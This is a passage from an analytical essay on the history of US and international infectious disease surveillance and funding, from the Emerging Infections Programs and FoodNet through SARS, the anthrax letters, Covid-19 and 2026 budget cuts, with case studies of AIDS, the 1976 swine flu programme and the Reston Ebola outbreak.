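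Many infections are never reported because the patient does not see a doctor or the doctor does not order a test. GAO cites an estimate that Americans had 340 million episodes of acute diarrhoea a year. Only 7 percent of those who fell ill sought treatment, and doctors ordered a stool test for 22 percent of those who did. Fewer than one episode in fifty therefore produced a result that could be reported. A new infection that was mild in most people could spread widely and unnoticed until it killed someone frail.

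The Emerging Infections Programs, which began in 1995, use active surveillance to reduce these losses. In each program, CDC pays a state health department, which works with universities, hospitals and local officials. Staff contact laboratories regularly and ask for every case of certain infections among the residents of a defined area. Because they know the area's population, they can calculate a rate of disease rather than just a count. According to *Disease Surveillance and the Academic, Clinical, and Public Health Communities*, the areas had about 36 million residents in total, who roughly resembled the national population in age, sex, race and urban residence. CDC could therefore estimate national rates without paying for active surveillance in every state.

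The best-known part of the programme is FoodNet, which tracks infections that commonly spread through food. CDC epidemiologists proposed such a system in the late 1980s and early 1990s, but the money was not available until after contaminated hamburgers had killed four children (Henao, Jones and colleagues, 2015, *Foodborne Diseases Active Surveillance Network*).

A smaller project came closer to what the IOM's committee had wanted. Four states looked for unexplained deaths and severe illnesses among previously healthy people under 50. This approach can find a disease that is on no list, because investigators start with the patient's condition and then look for the cause. One state had long required doctors to report such cases, but its epidemiologist told GAO that nobody had tried to analyse the reports or make them more complete until CDC's money arrived.

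The second main programme gave money to states for basic capacity. Health departments used it to hire and train staff, buy computers and laboratory equipment, and set up electronic reporting. The grants were small. In 1997 the seven states with Emerging Infections Programs shared $5.8 million, and the 22 recipients of capacity grants shared $4.3 million, with no award larger than $379,000.

Both sets of grants helped build PulseNet, the clearest example of how the new technology worked. A laboratory cuts up the DNA of bacteria from a patient, separates the pieces by size to produce a pattern like a bar code, and compares it electronically with patterns from other laboratories. If patients in different towns have bacteria with the same pattern, they probably caught them from the same source. In 1997 Colorado's laboratory found matching patterns in 13 patients, whose cases might otherwise have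 seemed unrelated. A federal laboratory matched the patterns to ground beef from packages that two of the patients had used, and the manufacturer recalled 25 million pounds of meat. PulseNet grew from 10 laboratories in 1996 to 46 state and two local ones by 2001, along with federal food safety laboratories (Swaminathan, Barrett and colleagues, 2001, *PulseNet*).

### Watching the rest of the world

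No such chain of reporting existed worldwide. WHO officials described global surveillance as a "network of networks", a loose collection of national health services, laboratories, military units, charities and news media. GAO found that it worked well for a few diseases. For influenza, 111 national centres in 83 countries collected virus samples so that manufacturers could update the vaccine each year. Between 1988 and 1997, the vaccines matched 12 of the 13 strains that circulated widely. Polio had its own network of 148 laboratories.

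Governments paid for polio and influenza surveillance because polio could be eradicated and influenza could cause a pandemic at any time. Campaigners could set a target and measure progress towards it. Nobody could do that for diseases that had yet to appear, and surveillance for emerging infections remained poor. Ebola and similar diseases could spread unnoticed for weeks or months, and the authorities often learned of an outbreak because patients had started arriving at a hospital.

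Even the diseases that countries had a legal duty to report went largely uncounted. The International Health Regulations, the only binding agreement on disease reporting, covered just cholera, plague and yellow fever. Countries notified WHO of about 9,200 cholera deaths in 1999, while experts thought the real number was close to 120,000. WHO officials estimated that yellow fever cases were up to 500 times more common than reported. Countries sometimes hid outbreaks to protect trade, but many could not count the cases. A CDC official said Zimbabwe had two people working on surveillance at the national level. Clinic staff also saw little point in filling in forms when a report brought no help.

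Three newer systems tried to get around these problems by using information from outside official channels.

Stephen Morse helped found ProMED, the Program for Monitoring Emerging Diseases, which began as an email list in 1994. A doctor, vet or reader of a local newspaper sends in a report of an unusual illness. A specialist moderator checks whether it is plausible, adds a comment and sends it to subscribers around the world, some of whom may know more. Nobody needs a government's permission to take part. The list costs little to run, but it depends on somebody noticing the illness and being willing to report it.

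Canada's health department developed the Global Public Health Intelligence Network (GPHIN) with WHO in the late 1990s. Its software searches news reports for words that suggest an outbreak, and analysts discard the irrelevant reports and pass on the rest. This can reveal an outbreak that a government would prefer to keep quiet, if local journalists have written about it. Hughes and Drotman report that Lederberg supported both ProMED and GPHIN.

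WHO's Global Outbreak Alert and Response Network, which began in 2000, follows up rumours of outbreaks. WHO staff ask the government concerned whether the rumour is true. If it is and the government wants help, the network finds epidemiologists, laboratory scientists and supplies from its member institutions. *Challenges to Global Surveillance and Response to Infectious Disease Outbreaks* (Hitchcock, Chamberlain and colleagues, 2007) reviewed 14 international programmes for surveillance and response, so by then networks were no longer in short supply.

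### SARS and the regulations of 2005

SARS tested these systems in 2003. The first cases occurred in Guangdong, in southern China, in November 2002. GPHIN picked up Chinese news reports of a respiratory outbreak that month, but they attracted little attention among many reports of ordinary influenza. On 10 February 2003 ProMED circulated a question from an American doctor who had heard of deaths and closed hospitals in Guangzhou. The next day China told WHO of 305 cases and five deaths. The old regulations had not required China to report the outbreak, because they covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever.

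Later that month, an infected doctor from the mainland stayed at a Hong Kong hotel and passed the virus to other guests, who carried it to Vietnam, Singapore and Canada. WHO issued its global alert on 12 March. Hospitals isolated patients, health workers traced their contacts, and by July they had stopped the epidemic, after about 8,100 cases and 774 deaths. They were also lucky that people with SARS were usually most infectious after they had become obviously ill. Informal surveillance had found the outbreak before China officially reported it, but by then it had been spreading for three months.

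Countries had been discussing new regulations since 1995, and SARS pushed them to agree. The International Health Regulations of 2005, which came into force in 2007, replaced the short list of diseases with a test that officials could apply to any event. They ask four questions:

1. Is the effect on public health serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
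4. Is there a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade?

If the answer to any two is yes, the country must notify WHO within 24 hours of the assessment. A single case of smallpox, wild polio, SARS or a new type of human influenza always requires notification. WHO may also act on unofficial reports, such as those from ProMED, and ask a government to verify them. WHO's director-general can declare an international emergency on the advice of a committee.

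This was a large change in the law, because even an unnamed disease could now trigger a duty to report, which was what the IOM's committee had wanted from surveillance in 1992. But WHO cannot fine a country that fails to report or inspect it without consent, and a country that reports promptly still risks losing tourists and exports. The regulations also required every country to build basic surveillance and laboratory capacity by 2012, but rich countries had accepted no firm obligation to pay for it, and most countries missed the deadline.

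### The budget before and after the anthrax letters

No single series of figures covers the whole period. For the 1990s, the best evidence on CDC's funding comes from its directors' requests to Congress: Satcher (1996); Satcher (1997), in *Testimony on the President's FY 1988 Budget Request* (a misprint for 1998); and Koplan (1999), in *CDC Fiscal Year 2000 Budget Request*. A table in CDC's *FY 2004 Appropriation* covers later years. NIAID's figures come from Fauci, Touchette and Folkers (2005), in *Emerging Infectious Diseases*. The years below are fiscal years, which begin the previous October.

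| Year | Budget line | $ million | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | CDC, emerging infections | 1 | Funding |
| 1994 | NIAID, emerging infections | 47.2 | Funding |
| 1997 | CDC, the 1994 plan | 45 | Request |
| 1998 | CDC, infectious diseases | 25 | Requested increase |
| 1998 | USAID, surveillance and control abroad | 50 | Funding |
| 1999 | Health department, emerging infections | 79 | Funding |
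| 1999 | CDC and Food and Drug Administration, food safety | 68.5 | Funding |
| 2000 | CDC, capacity for emerging infections | 10 | Requested increase |
| 2000 | CDC, readiness for terrorism | 138 | Requested increase |
| 2003 | CDC, emerging infections including SARS | 316.4 | Funding |
| 2004 | CDC, emerging infections including SARS | 317.0 | Funding |
| 2004 | CDC, emerging infections (narrower figure) | over 190 | Funding |
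| 2005 | NIAID, emerging infections | 1,740 | Estimate |

The two figures for CDC in 2004 differ by more than $120 million. The lower one, $190 million, comes from Hughes and Drotman, who write that CDC's funding grew nearly 200-fold from $1 million in 1994. CDC obviously spent more than $1 million on emerging infections in 1994, since its surveillance grants to states alone came to over $40 million and included money for HIV and tuberculosis. The $1 million must therefore be the new budget line that Congress created for the plan, and the $190 million is presumably for the same line. The higher figure comes from sorting CDC's spending by disease, so it probably also includes older programmes and the response to SARS. Neither source defines its category, so this is an inference, but it explains both figures. It also means that the 200-fold growth is mostly a result of the new line's small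 initial budget.

The health department's $79 million for 1999 raises a similar problem. If it had included all of NIAID's research, which already cost $47 million in 1994, at most $32 million would have been left for CDC. CDC had asked for more than that two years earlier, so most of the $79 million was probably CDC's. If so, about two-fifths of the rise in CDC's budget line between 1994 and 2004 had happened by 1999. Hughes told Congress that USAID had received a further $50 million for work abroad in 1998.

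All of this came before the anthrax letters of September and October 2001, when somebody posted spores to journalists and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. Fiscal year 2002 had just begun, so the figures up to 2001 show what the campaign achieved without the letters. The campaign had won tens of millions of dollars a year, or perhaps somewhat over a hundred million if food safety and foreign aid are included.

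Fear of terrorism was already attracting larger sums by then. In February 1999 Koplan asked for an extra $138 million to prepare health departments for terrorism, compared with $10 million to build their capacity for emerging infections. Of the terrorism money, $40 million was for an electronic network that would also track ordinary disease, so health departments had good reason to cite terrorism when they wanted better computers.

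Funding rose sharply after the anthrax letters of 2001. In 1997, CDC's three main grant programmes for infectious disease in the states provided about $20 million. In 2002, CDC distributed about $918 million to states and large cities for emergency preparedness. NIAID's spending on emerging infections rose from 4 percent of its budget in 1994 to about 40 percent in 2005. Most of that increase came after 2001, as Congress raised NIH's budget for defence against biological weapons from about $50 million to around $1.5 billion in two years. NIAID would have grown anyway, because Congress doubled NIH's whole budget between 1998 and 2003. But from 1994 to 2005 its research on emerging infections grew 37-fold, while its other research grew about two-and-a-half-fold.

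The anthrax letters killed only five people, but they had such an effect because they were deliberate, they arrived within weeks of the attacks of 11 September, and some went to the people who set the budget. Preparedness money often paid for laboratories and epidemiologists that were useful in any outbreak. It also drew scientists and health departments towards anthrax and smallpox, which were less likely to make Americans ill than influenza or resistant bacteria.

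### How surveillance creates demand for itself

Once a government funds surveillance, it gets evidence that can justify more funding. *Disease Control Priorities in Developing Countries* (2006) introduces surveillance with the saying "What gets measured gets done."

Suppose that $I$ people catch an infection in a year. The number of cases that reach the health department is

$$C = I \times v \times t \times r$$

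where $v$ is the share of them who see a doctor, $t$ the share of those patients who have the right test, and $r$ the share of positive results that somebody reports. If a grant pays for twice as many tests, $t$ doubles and so does $C$, although nobody extra is ill. An official who looks only at $C$ will see an epidemic.

Much of this evidence is useful. By comparing the DNA patterns of a dangerous strain of *E. coli*, Minnesota's laboratory found ten outbreaks in 1994 and 1995, almost half of which older methods would have missed. The outbreaks were real, and epidemiologists removed the sources once they knew about them. Some of the evidence is harder to interpret. In one state, reports of whooping cough rose after a child died of it. The laboratory director told GAO that he wanted to test specimens to find out whether this was an outbreak or whether worried doctors were reporting more cases,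 but he did not have the staff.

Surveillance also depends on funding. CDC paid for tuberculosis programmes in every state, and 49 of the 54 states that tracked the disease (GAO's count of "states" included territories and New York City) had laboratories that tested for drug resistance. It funded active surveillance of penicillin-resistant pneumococcus, a common cause of pneumonia, in only eight states. Just 37 states tracked it, and only about half of those had laboratory support. States that can't test for resistant infections report no cases, which gives legislators no reason to fund testing. When CDC stopped monitoring drug resistance in tuberculosis in 1986, it lost the data that might have persuaded Congress to restart the monitoring.

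Active surveillance of a fixed population partly solves the problem of false increases. FoodNet's staff know how many people live in their areas and can ask laboratories whether they have changed their tests, so they can estimate how much of a rise is real. FoodNet's figures can also fall, which makes their increases more credible. The government adopted the figures to measure progress towards its national food poisoning targets, which gave other agencies a reason to defend the programme.

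### What GAO found in 1999

Five years after CDC's plan, GAO surveyed state laboratory directors and state epidemiologists, who said the system was basically sound but had serious gaps. More than half of state laboratories did no surveillance testing for hepatitis C or penicillin-resistant pneumococcus. Of the 55 epidemiologists who replied, 44 said their programmes left out or neglected important diseases. Most blamed a shortage of money and staff. Programme managers usually make this complaint, but the auditors also found problems that were easier to verify.

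Information moved slowly. Two large commercial laboratories stored their results electronically but had to print them for local health departments. About 40 percent of local health officials who answered another survey lacked computers good enough to share data quickly. CDC ran more than 100 data systems, many of which could not exchange information, so state staff typed the same case into several of them. During the 1993 hantavirus outbreak, investigators had to work through paper printouts because they could not combine the databases.

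CDC helped quickly in emergencies, but some states had waited up to a year for it to identify unusual organisms when nobody seemed to be in danger. This was a weakness in a programme on emerging infections, because the first cases of a new disease may seem unusual but not urgent. Still, most state officials thought highly of CDC's help. Of the 33 who gave a view on its combined grants for laboratories and epidemiology, 85 percent said the money had greatly or significantly improved their surveillance.

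GAO's main criticism was that nobody had agreed what a state health department should be able to do. Without a minimum standard, Congress could not tell how much money was enough. A federal report in November 2000 identified the gaps but did not set the standards. According to GAO's follow-up, CDC and the federal health department agreed on them only later, as they prepared to distribute the preparedness grants, and some of the definitions remained rather general. Two years after the anthrax letters, GAO's *Infectious Diseases* (2003) still reported gaps in state and local surveillance, despite the additional money.

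### Covid-19

In October 2019 an index produced by Johns Hopkins University and the Nuclear Threat Initiative ranked the United States first of 195 countries for its readiness for epidemics. More than 1.1 million Americans have since died of Covid-19.

The first failures were in China. After SARS, the Chinese government had built an electronic system for hospitals to report unusual pneumonia directly to Beijing. But in December 2019, hospitals in Wuhan left the matter to local officials, who reprimanded doctors for warning colleagues. The informal networks worked much as their designers had hoped. ProMED sent out a report on 30 December, within hours of local notices appearing online, and WHO asked China for information on 1 January. These networks could only pass on public information, however, and by then the virus had been spreading for weeks. People without symptoms also spread it, so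 isolating the visibly ill, which had stopped SARS, was not enough.

GPHIN did worse with COVID-19 than it had in 2002. Canadian officials had decided that it should concentrate on domestic matters, and its international alerts stopped in 2019. Canada's auditor general found in 2021 that GPHIN had issued no alert about the new virus. A surveillance system that has found nothing alarming for years is easy to cut, and the cut does no visible harm until the next outbreak.

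In the United States, CDC developed a test quickly but sent state laboratories kits with a faulty component in early February 2020. Most of these laboratories could not test for about three weeks, and federal rules made it hard for hospitals and companies to use their own tests. $t$ was close to zero, so the official count stayed low while the infection spread. Later, health departments received results by fax, and for much of the first year volunteers working with *The Atlantic* compiled some of the most complete national figures on testing. Twenty-one years earlier, GAO had described nearly the same weaknesses in data systems.

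The programmes of the 1990s had some value. Laboratories published the virus's genome within two weeks of the first international reports, and research that NIAID had funded on related coronaviruses helped companies design vaccines in days. But surveillance only gives a government the chance to act early. Many governments, including the American one, had several weeks' warning in January and February 2020 and did little with it.

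Congress responded with very large emergency appropriations. The Congressional Research Service's *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) Funding Overview* (2026) says these included multi-year money for general needs, such as modern data systems. Most of it was temporary. Shortly before the pandemic, President Trump had asked Congress to cut CDC's line for emerging and zoonotic (animal-borne) infections from $568 million in 2019 to $372 million in 2020, according to *CDC Emerging & Zoonotic Infectious Diseases*, a summary by InterAction, an alliance of aid organisations.

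### Budgets and WHO membership in 2026

On paper, CDC's budget has held up fairly well. Congress gave its core programmes $9.227 billion for 2026, almost the same as the year before, and raised the line for emerging and zoonotic infections from $760 million to $781 million. The $781 million is 37 percent more than in 2019, although inflation accounts for most of the increase.

The administration has been less willing to spend the money. In March 2025 the health department announced plans to cut about 2,400 jobs at CDC. The Congressional Research Service found that by 13 May 2026 the department had terminated 444 CDC grants with $5.78 billion still unspent. Congress reacted by writing the amounts for individual CDC programmes into law, whereas before they had appeared only in an accompanying statement. It also required three days' notice before the department ends a grant, and 60 days' notice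 before it moves CDC's work elsewhere.

The administration has requested $5.485 billion for CDC's core programmes in 2027. This is a cut of about 18 percent after allowing for programmes that would move to other agencies, or somewhat more if cuts to those programmes are included. Without allowing for the moves, the reduction is 41 percent.

Surveillance has also narrowed. FoodNet used to require its sites to report on eight infections. Since July 2025, CDC has required data on only two, *Salmonella* and the *E. coli* strains that produce Shiga toxin. *Tracking Illnesses Caused by Four Foodborne Pathogens Over Four Decades* notes that reporting on the other six, including *Campylobacter* and *Listeria*, is now voluntary. If some sites stop reporting, the number of known cases will fall even if just as many people are ill.

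The United States left WHO on 22 January 2026. President Trump had given notice on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. His administration has also rejected the amendments to the International Health Regulations that other countries agreed after Covid. WHO, whose largest donor had been the United States, cut its planned budget for 2026 and 2027 by about a fifth. The loss of expertise may matter as much as the loss of money. In 2001 GAO described CDC as the largest single source of both expertise and funding for international surveillance and response.

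## What outbreaks and deaths contributed

In its 1994 plan, CDC complained that money for surveillance went mainly to diseases that had already caused a crisis. The campaign for emerging infections wanted money to find diseases that had not yet harmed anyone, so on that pattern it should have failed. It partly succeeded, but it did so during the AIDS epidemic, which had killed more than 170,000 Americans by the end of 1992. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the success was due to the campaigners' arguments and how much to the deaths.

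### Outbreaks from AIDS to Ebola

| Outbreak | Cases | Deaths | Official response |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDS in the United States, to the end of 1992 | About 250,000 | Over 170,000 | A blood test in 1985, a law to fund care in 1990, and NIH research spending that rose from about $3 million in 1982 to over $800 million in 1992 |
| Tuberculosis in New York City, 1992 | 3,811, of which over 400 resisted the two main drugs | At least 70 percent of patients in several hospital outbreaks of resistant strains | A federal task force, isolation rooms, and health workers who watched patients take their pills |
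| *E. coli* O157:H7 in hamburgers, January 1993 | Over 500 confirmed | At least 4 | A ban on the strain in ground beef in 1994 |
| *Cryptosporidium* in Milwaukee's water, spring 1993 | About 403,000 | 55 | Better filtration in the city and stricter federal water rules |
| Hantavirus, first noticed in the Southwest in May 1993 | Over 60 by early 1994 | More than half of those | An investigation that identified the virus within weeks, and advice on avoiding rodents |
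| Plague in Surat and elsewhere in India, 1994 | About 880 suspected | 54 | Cancelled flights, and checks on passengers in several countries |
| Ebola in Kikwit, Zaire, 1995 | 315 | About 250 | An international medical team, and guidance for American hospitals |

The figures for hantavirus and for illness in Milwaukee come from CDC's plan, and the number of deaths in Milwaukee from GAO.

AIDS killed far more people than the other six combined, yet the government was slow to spend money on it. Doctors described the first American cases in June 1981, and more than a hundred Americans had died by the end of that year. In 1976, an unexplained pneumonia that killed 34 people after an American Legion convention in Philadelphia had become national news at once. The Philadelphia victims were mostly older veterans, while the first AIDS patients were mostly gay men and people who injected drugs, and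 the Reagan administration showed little wish to talk about them. Krause, who directed NIAID until 1984, conceded in *The Swine Flu Episode and the Fog of Epidemics* (2006) that "we may have acted too slowly". Spending rose after scientists found the virus, transfusions infected people outside the first risk groups, and activists organised.

The campaigners took AIDS as proof that a new disease could still spread around the world. Lederberg wrote that it had "taken AIDS to provoke a new look" at infection in the United States. Krause's experience is a rough test of that claim. He published *The Restless Tide* in 1981, and it changed little. Nearly the same argument succeeded after the 1989 conference, by which time doctors had reported almost 100,000 American cases of AIDS and more than half of those patients had died. The comparison is imperfect because the campaigners of 1989 also had Lederberg's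 reputation, a name for the problem and, before long, a list of requests. But it is hard to believe these would have been enough without AIDS.

Congress gave AIDS money to AIDS programmes, so the campaign did not benefit from it directly. Satcher (1996), in *Testimony on the President's FY 1997 Budget Request for CDC*, asked for $617 million to prevent HIV and $45 million for the emerging infections plan. AIDS had killed over 40,000 Americans in the previous year, more than 400 times as many as the three American outbreaks of 1993 combined. But CDC requested only about 14 times as much for HIV prevention as for the plan, which would have received almost nothing if funding had depended on deaths alone.

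Tuberculosis frightened New Yorkers because the cure was ceasing to work. In an April 1991 survey of the city's tuberculosis patients, about one in five had a strain that resisted both main drugs. Most of those who died in the hospital outbreaks also had HIV. The city already knew how to respond, and when it paid health workers to watch patients swallow each dose, cases fell by about a fifth in two years. Even so, CDC's 1998 plan update, *Preventing Emerging Infectious Diseases*, described one resistant strain as endemic in the city.

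The three American outbreaks of 1993 began within five months of one another. A fast-food chain sold undercooked hamburgers containing a dangerous strain of *E. coli*. In Milwaukee, a parasite that survives chlorine got through a water treatment plant. CDC pointed out that scientists had recognised both microbes as important causes of human disease by the early 1980s, but that public health authorities had not given either enough attention since.

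Hantavirus made the fewest people ill of the three, but it probably helped the campaign most. Hantaviruses in laboratory rats had prompted Lederberg's first enquiry in 1987. The new outbreak came from a related virus, which killed healthy young adults in New Mexico and Arizona by filling their lungs with fluid. No state had the disease on its list, since nobody had known it existed, and the authorities found out because doctors noticed a connection between several sudden deaths. The IOM's committee had described this kind of event seven months earlier, and CDC put the virus on the cover of its plan.

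The outbreaks in Surat and Kikwit killed about 300 people, none of them American. Hundreds of thousands of people fled Surat, and American officials watched for plague among arriving passengers but found no cases. Relias Media reported that after Kikwit, CDC quickly issued guidance to American hospitals in case one of them admitted an Ebola patient. At a meeting in New York in June 1995, the city's health commissioner, Margaret Hamburg, called both outbreaks reminders that the world was a "global village" (Hughes 1995, *Conference on "Emerging Infectious Diseases"*).

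Few people said this about cholera, which had returned to the Americas in 1991 after almost a century. By June 1994 it had caused more than a million cases and nearly 10,000 deaths, Satcher wrote in the first issue of CDC's journal. It had killed over thirty times as many people as the outbreaks in Surat and Kikwit, and much closer to the United States. But cholera was an old disease with a cheap and effective treatment, and it mostly killed people who had no clean water.

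### What came first

| Date | Campaign and government | Outbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| May 1989 | Conference on emerging viruses | AIDS spreading |
| Late 1989 | | Ebola in monkeys at Reston, Virginia |
| 1991 | IOM committee starts work | Resistant tuberculosis in New York, cholera in Latin America |
| October 1992 | IOM releases its report | |
| December 1992 | CDC starts on its plan | |
| January to May 1993 | CDC consults outside experts | *E. coli*, *Cryptosporidium*, hantavirus |
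| October 1993 | CDC's first budget line for emerging infections, $1 million | |
| April 1994 | CDC releases its plan | |
| September 1994 | | Plague in India |
| December 1994 | White House working group convenes | |
| May 1995 | World Health Assembly passes a resolution on emerging infections | Ebola in Kikwit |
| June 1996 | Presidential directive | |

CDC's James Hughes wrote in 1998 that the IOM's report and the three outbreaks of 1993 had "spurred on" the plan. Work on the plan began a month before the first of those outbreaks, so they cannot have started it. They happened while CDC was consulting on it and gave its authors recent American examples for almost every point they wanted to make.

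The resolution of May 1995 has a similar history. It followed expert meetings on emerging infections that WHO held in April 1994 and January 1995, though it looks like a reaction to the Ebola outbreak in Kikwit because the World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, passed it in the same week that laboratory tests confirmed the virus there. The origin of the White House working group is less clear. Hughes and Drotman trace it to the IOM's report, but the group met three months after the plague in India, which may have hurried it along.

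Funding lagged behind planning. Congress settled CDC's first budget line for emerging infections after all three outbreaks of 1993, yet it was only $1 million. The amount was small partly because the president had sent Congress that year's budget request in April, before anyone knew of the new hantavirus, and partly because CDC had no finished plan to fund. Funding grew after CDC published its plan, but by fiscal year 1997 it covered only about a third of what the plan recommended.

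### Did the report decide what the outbreaks paid for?

One possible explanation for this sequence is that the IOM's report brought in little money on its own, but determined what Congress funded once the outbreaks had made it willing to spend. The IOM's earlier reports support the idea that a report alone had little effect. They included *The Future of Public Health* and a 1987 report on the country's capacity to deal with tropical diseases. According to CDC's plan, the 1987 report showed that the United States was poorly prepared to recognise or control infections from the tropics, the source of Ebola and Lassa fever. CDC was still making the same complaint seven years later.

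Outbreaks without a list of requests did not achieve much either. The Philadelphia pneumonia, later named Legionnaires' disease, made headlines for months, and CDC eventually discovered the bacterium that caused it. When Satcher asked Congress for $4 million for urgent renovations in 1996, he said the laboratory where CDC made the discovery was still in use, "essentially unchanged" after twenty years.

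When outbreaks did lead to action, it was usually aimed at the disease involved. *E. coli* led to new rules for meat, *Cryptosporidium* to new rules for water, and tuberculosis to money for tuberculosis clinics. None of these measures would have helped find the next unknown virus. The best evidence that the report redirected some of the money is a small project in which four states investigated unexplained deaths among healthy people under 50. No victims' families or industry had lobbied for it, and it addressed the committee's main worry, a disease that no one was watching for.

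CDC also knew how to run such programmes. *Cultivation of an Adaptive Domestic Network for Surveillance and Evaluation* traces the Emerging Infections Programs to the IOM's report, CDC's plan and projects that began in the 1970s. In those projects, CDC and health departments actively counted cases of toxic shock syndrome, listeriosis and meningitis in fixed populations. Officials already trusted this method, and the IOM's report gave them a reason to expand it.

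The explanation is roughly right, but it slightly understates the report's influence. CDC began planning within two months of the report's release, without a new outbreak to prompt it. The planning cost almost nothing, but without it the agency would have had no draft and no consultations under way when the events of 1993 occurred.

### Swine flu in 1976

The federal government had once acted before many people died. Within weeks of finding swine flu at Fort Dix, it set out to vaccinate the whole country. The virus had infected about 200 recruits there and killed one (Krause recalls "1 or 2 deaths"). CDC found that it resembled the 1918 virus and that people under 50 had no antibodies against it.

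*Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006) explains why officials decided so quickly. David Sencer, the CDC director who recommended the programme, lost his job over it, so the article is partly a defence, but it is frank about what went wrong. Manufacturers grew influenza vaccine in fertilised hens' eggs. They had just finished the next winter's supply and were about to slaughter the roosters, and restarting production after that would have taken several months. Officials therefore could not wait to see whether the virus spread.

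On 13 March CDC sent the health secretary its proposal, which set out four options. The government could leave matters to the market, vaccinate everyone with the help of the states, buy vaccine only for groups it already looked after, such as soldiers and the elderly, or run a purely federal programme. CDC preferred to vaccinate everyone, arguing in the memo that the administration "can tolerate unnecessary health expenditures better than unnecessary death and illness". President Ford announced the decision after a meeting that included Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin, the rival inventors of the polio vaccines. Congress provided $137 million.

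In January, before the Fort Dix outbreak, CDC proposed a law to compensate people injured by vaccines. The Surgeon General's office returned the proposal with a handwritten note that read "This is not a problem." Later that year, manufacturers refused to release the swine flu vaccine until the government protected them from lawsuits. The government gave in, but many people concluded that something must be wrong with the vaccine. Soon after vaccination began, three elderly people died after getting their injections at the same clinic. Investigators found no link between the vaccine and the deaths, but newspapers covered them heavily.

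Even so, the programme vaccinated about 45 million people in ten weeks. CDC's system for monitoring side effects detected more cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome than expected. *Vaccine Hesitancy*, a review, puts the excess at about one case per 100,000 people vaccinated, or around 450 cases. With no sign of the virus outside Fort Dix, officials stopped the programme on 16 December.

Later research suggests that the virus was never likely to cause a pandemic. Krause cites an estimate that each infected recruit passed it to 1.1 or 1.2 others. In the simplest model of an epidemic, the share $z$ of a fully susceptible population that eventually catches the disease satisfies

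$$z = 1 - e^{-R_0 z}$$

which gives 18 percent for an $R_0$ of 1.1 and 31 percent for 1.2. That would still be a large epidemic. But about a quarter of Americans were over 50, and many of them probably had some immunity from infections earlier in life. If all of them were immune, each case would have infected fewer than one other person on average, and the outbreak would have died out. Nobody had made this calculation in 1976.

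The programme was a reasonable bet given what officials knew then. If one in twenty of the 450 patients with Guillain-Barré syndrome died, the vaccine killed about 20 people. By the usual estimates, the pandemics of 1957 and 1968 killed about 70,000 and 34,000 Americans, an average of roughly 50,000. A vaccine that halved the risk of death for a fifth of the population would have prevented about 5,000 deaths in a similar pandemic. Vaccination could therefore be expected to prevent more deaths than it caused if the chance of such a pandemic was above roughly one in 200, and most of the experts thought it was much higher.

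Giving people the vaccine before the virus had spread is harder to defend. One member of CDC's advisory committee wanted to make the vaccine and store it, which would have avoided nearly all the harm. Kilbourne, who had developed the virus strain for the vaccine and had warned of a pandemic in *The New York Times*, still defended immediate vaccination thirty years later in *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century* (2006). His side argued that influenza spreads faster than clinics can vaccinate. It took ten weeks to vaccinate a fifth of the population, which suggests that they had a point.

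The public judged the programme by its outcome. Krause recalls a remark that officials had for the first time been blamed for an epidemic that did not happen. As late as July 1997, the chairman of the House Committee on International Relations opened a hearing, *The Threat to the United States from Emerging Infectious Diseases*, by saying that many of those present remembered Ford's warning of an epidemic "that failed to materialize". He wanted more action against infection, yet he felt he had to deal with the false alarm first.

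In 2009, a different swine influenza virus did cause a pandemic, but a milder one than expected. Many countries had ordered vaccine that arrived after the main wave and went unused. *Longitudinal Investigation of Public Trust in Institutions*, a Swiss study, describes a "crisis of public trust" that followed, in which people doubted the authorities' competence and motives. Apparently, an epidemic that is smaller than forecast can also damage trust.

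The 1976 episode also had a useful result, the first US national pandemic plan, which the government produced in 1978. Previously, American officials had mostly planned for a pandemic only after a new virus appeared, although a Surgeon General had proposed a general framework in 1960, according to *Pandemic Influenza Planning, United States, 1978–2008*.

### The monkeys at Reston

In late 1989, Ebola broke out among monkeys at Reston. King notes that four people developed antibodies, which showed they had been infected, but none became ill. CDC tightened its rules for monkey importers the following year. Otherwise little happened until October 1992, when the IOM's report cited the outbreak as an example and Preston made it famous.

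By 1997, Ebola had become part of the official case for action. At a House hearing that year, the chairman told members that Ebola cases had occurred in Africa and "even in the United States", but did not mention that the Americans had stayed healthy. An Army team showed the committee its protective suits and a sealed stretcher for infectious patients, and the chairman paused the hearing so that members could look at them. The senior Democrat said he could not remember the committee discussing infectious disease before.

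The Reston outbreak showed that a virus closely related to a deadly one could arrive in a Washington suburb in a shipment of animals and infect people there. The infected people did not become ill, but this was because of the virus itself, not the response. People could therefore treat the outbreak as either a lucky escape or a false alarm.

Most people treated the Reston outbreak as a lucky escape, even though the response to swine flu had become a standard example of overreaction. This was most likely because officials had asked almost nothing of the public. They had killed some monkeys and inspected some importers, but nobody had to take a vaccine, and no president had predicted an epidemic on television.

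### Antibiotic resistance

GAO reported in 1999 that resistant infections caught in hospital killed an estimated 19,000 Americans a year and cost up to $4 billion. That was about 200 times as many deaths as the three famous outbreaks of 1993 caused. Yet federal agencies did not agree on a joint action plan until 2001, and CDC did not receive a large sum for the problem until 2016, when it got $160 million.

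These deaths were easy to overlook because they happened one at a time, mostly among people who were already old or sick, in hospitals all over the country. A doctor might attribute a death to pneumonia or complications of surgery, so the total was an estimate. Responsibility was also spread widely. Satcher blamed doctors who prescribed antibiotics unnecessarily and patients who demanded them for colds. A single manufacturer could not solve the problem by recalling a product, as the meat company had done in 1997, nor could a city solve it by repairing a filter.

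Resistance did get attention when something new happened. In 1997, doctors in Japan and the United States reported *Staphylococcus aureus*, a common cause of hospital infections, that responded poorly to vancomycin, the last drug that still worked against some strains. CDC listed this among its reasons for updating its plan. The new strains had infected only a handful of people, while the older resistant strains were killing thousands but had done so for years and were no longer news.

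### Which features of the deaths mattered

Rosenthal and colleagues quote Morse's informal definition, that an infection is emerging if it could push a major story off page one. Morse was joking, but the definition fits these cases fairly well. Novelty seems to have drawn more attention than the number of deaths. About 30 deaths from an unknown lung disease did more for the campaign than nearly 10,000 deaths from cholera.

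Nearness also mattered. The Milwaukee and hamburger outbreaks could have struck almost any American family, and the victims had done nothing to be blamed for. Distant outbreaks mostly led American officials to protect hospitals and airports at home. The response to AIDS suggests that nearness was partly social, because its first victims lived in New York, San Francisco and Los Angeles but still received less sympathy than the veterans who fell ill after a convention.

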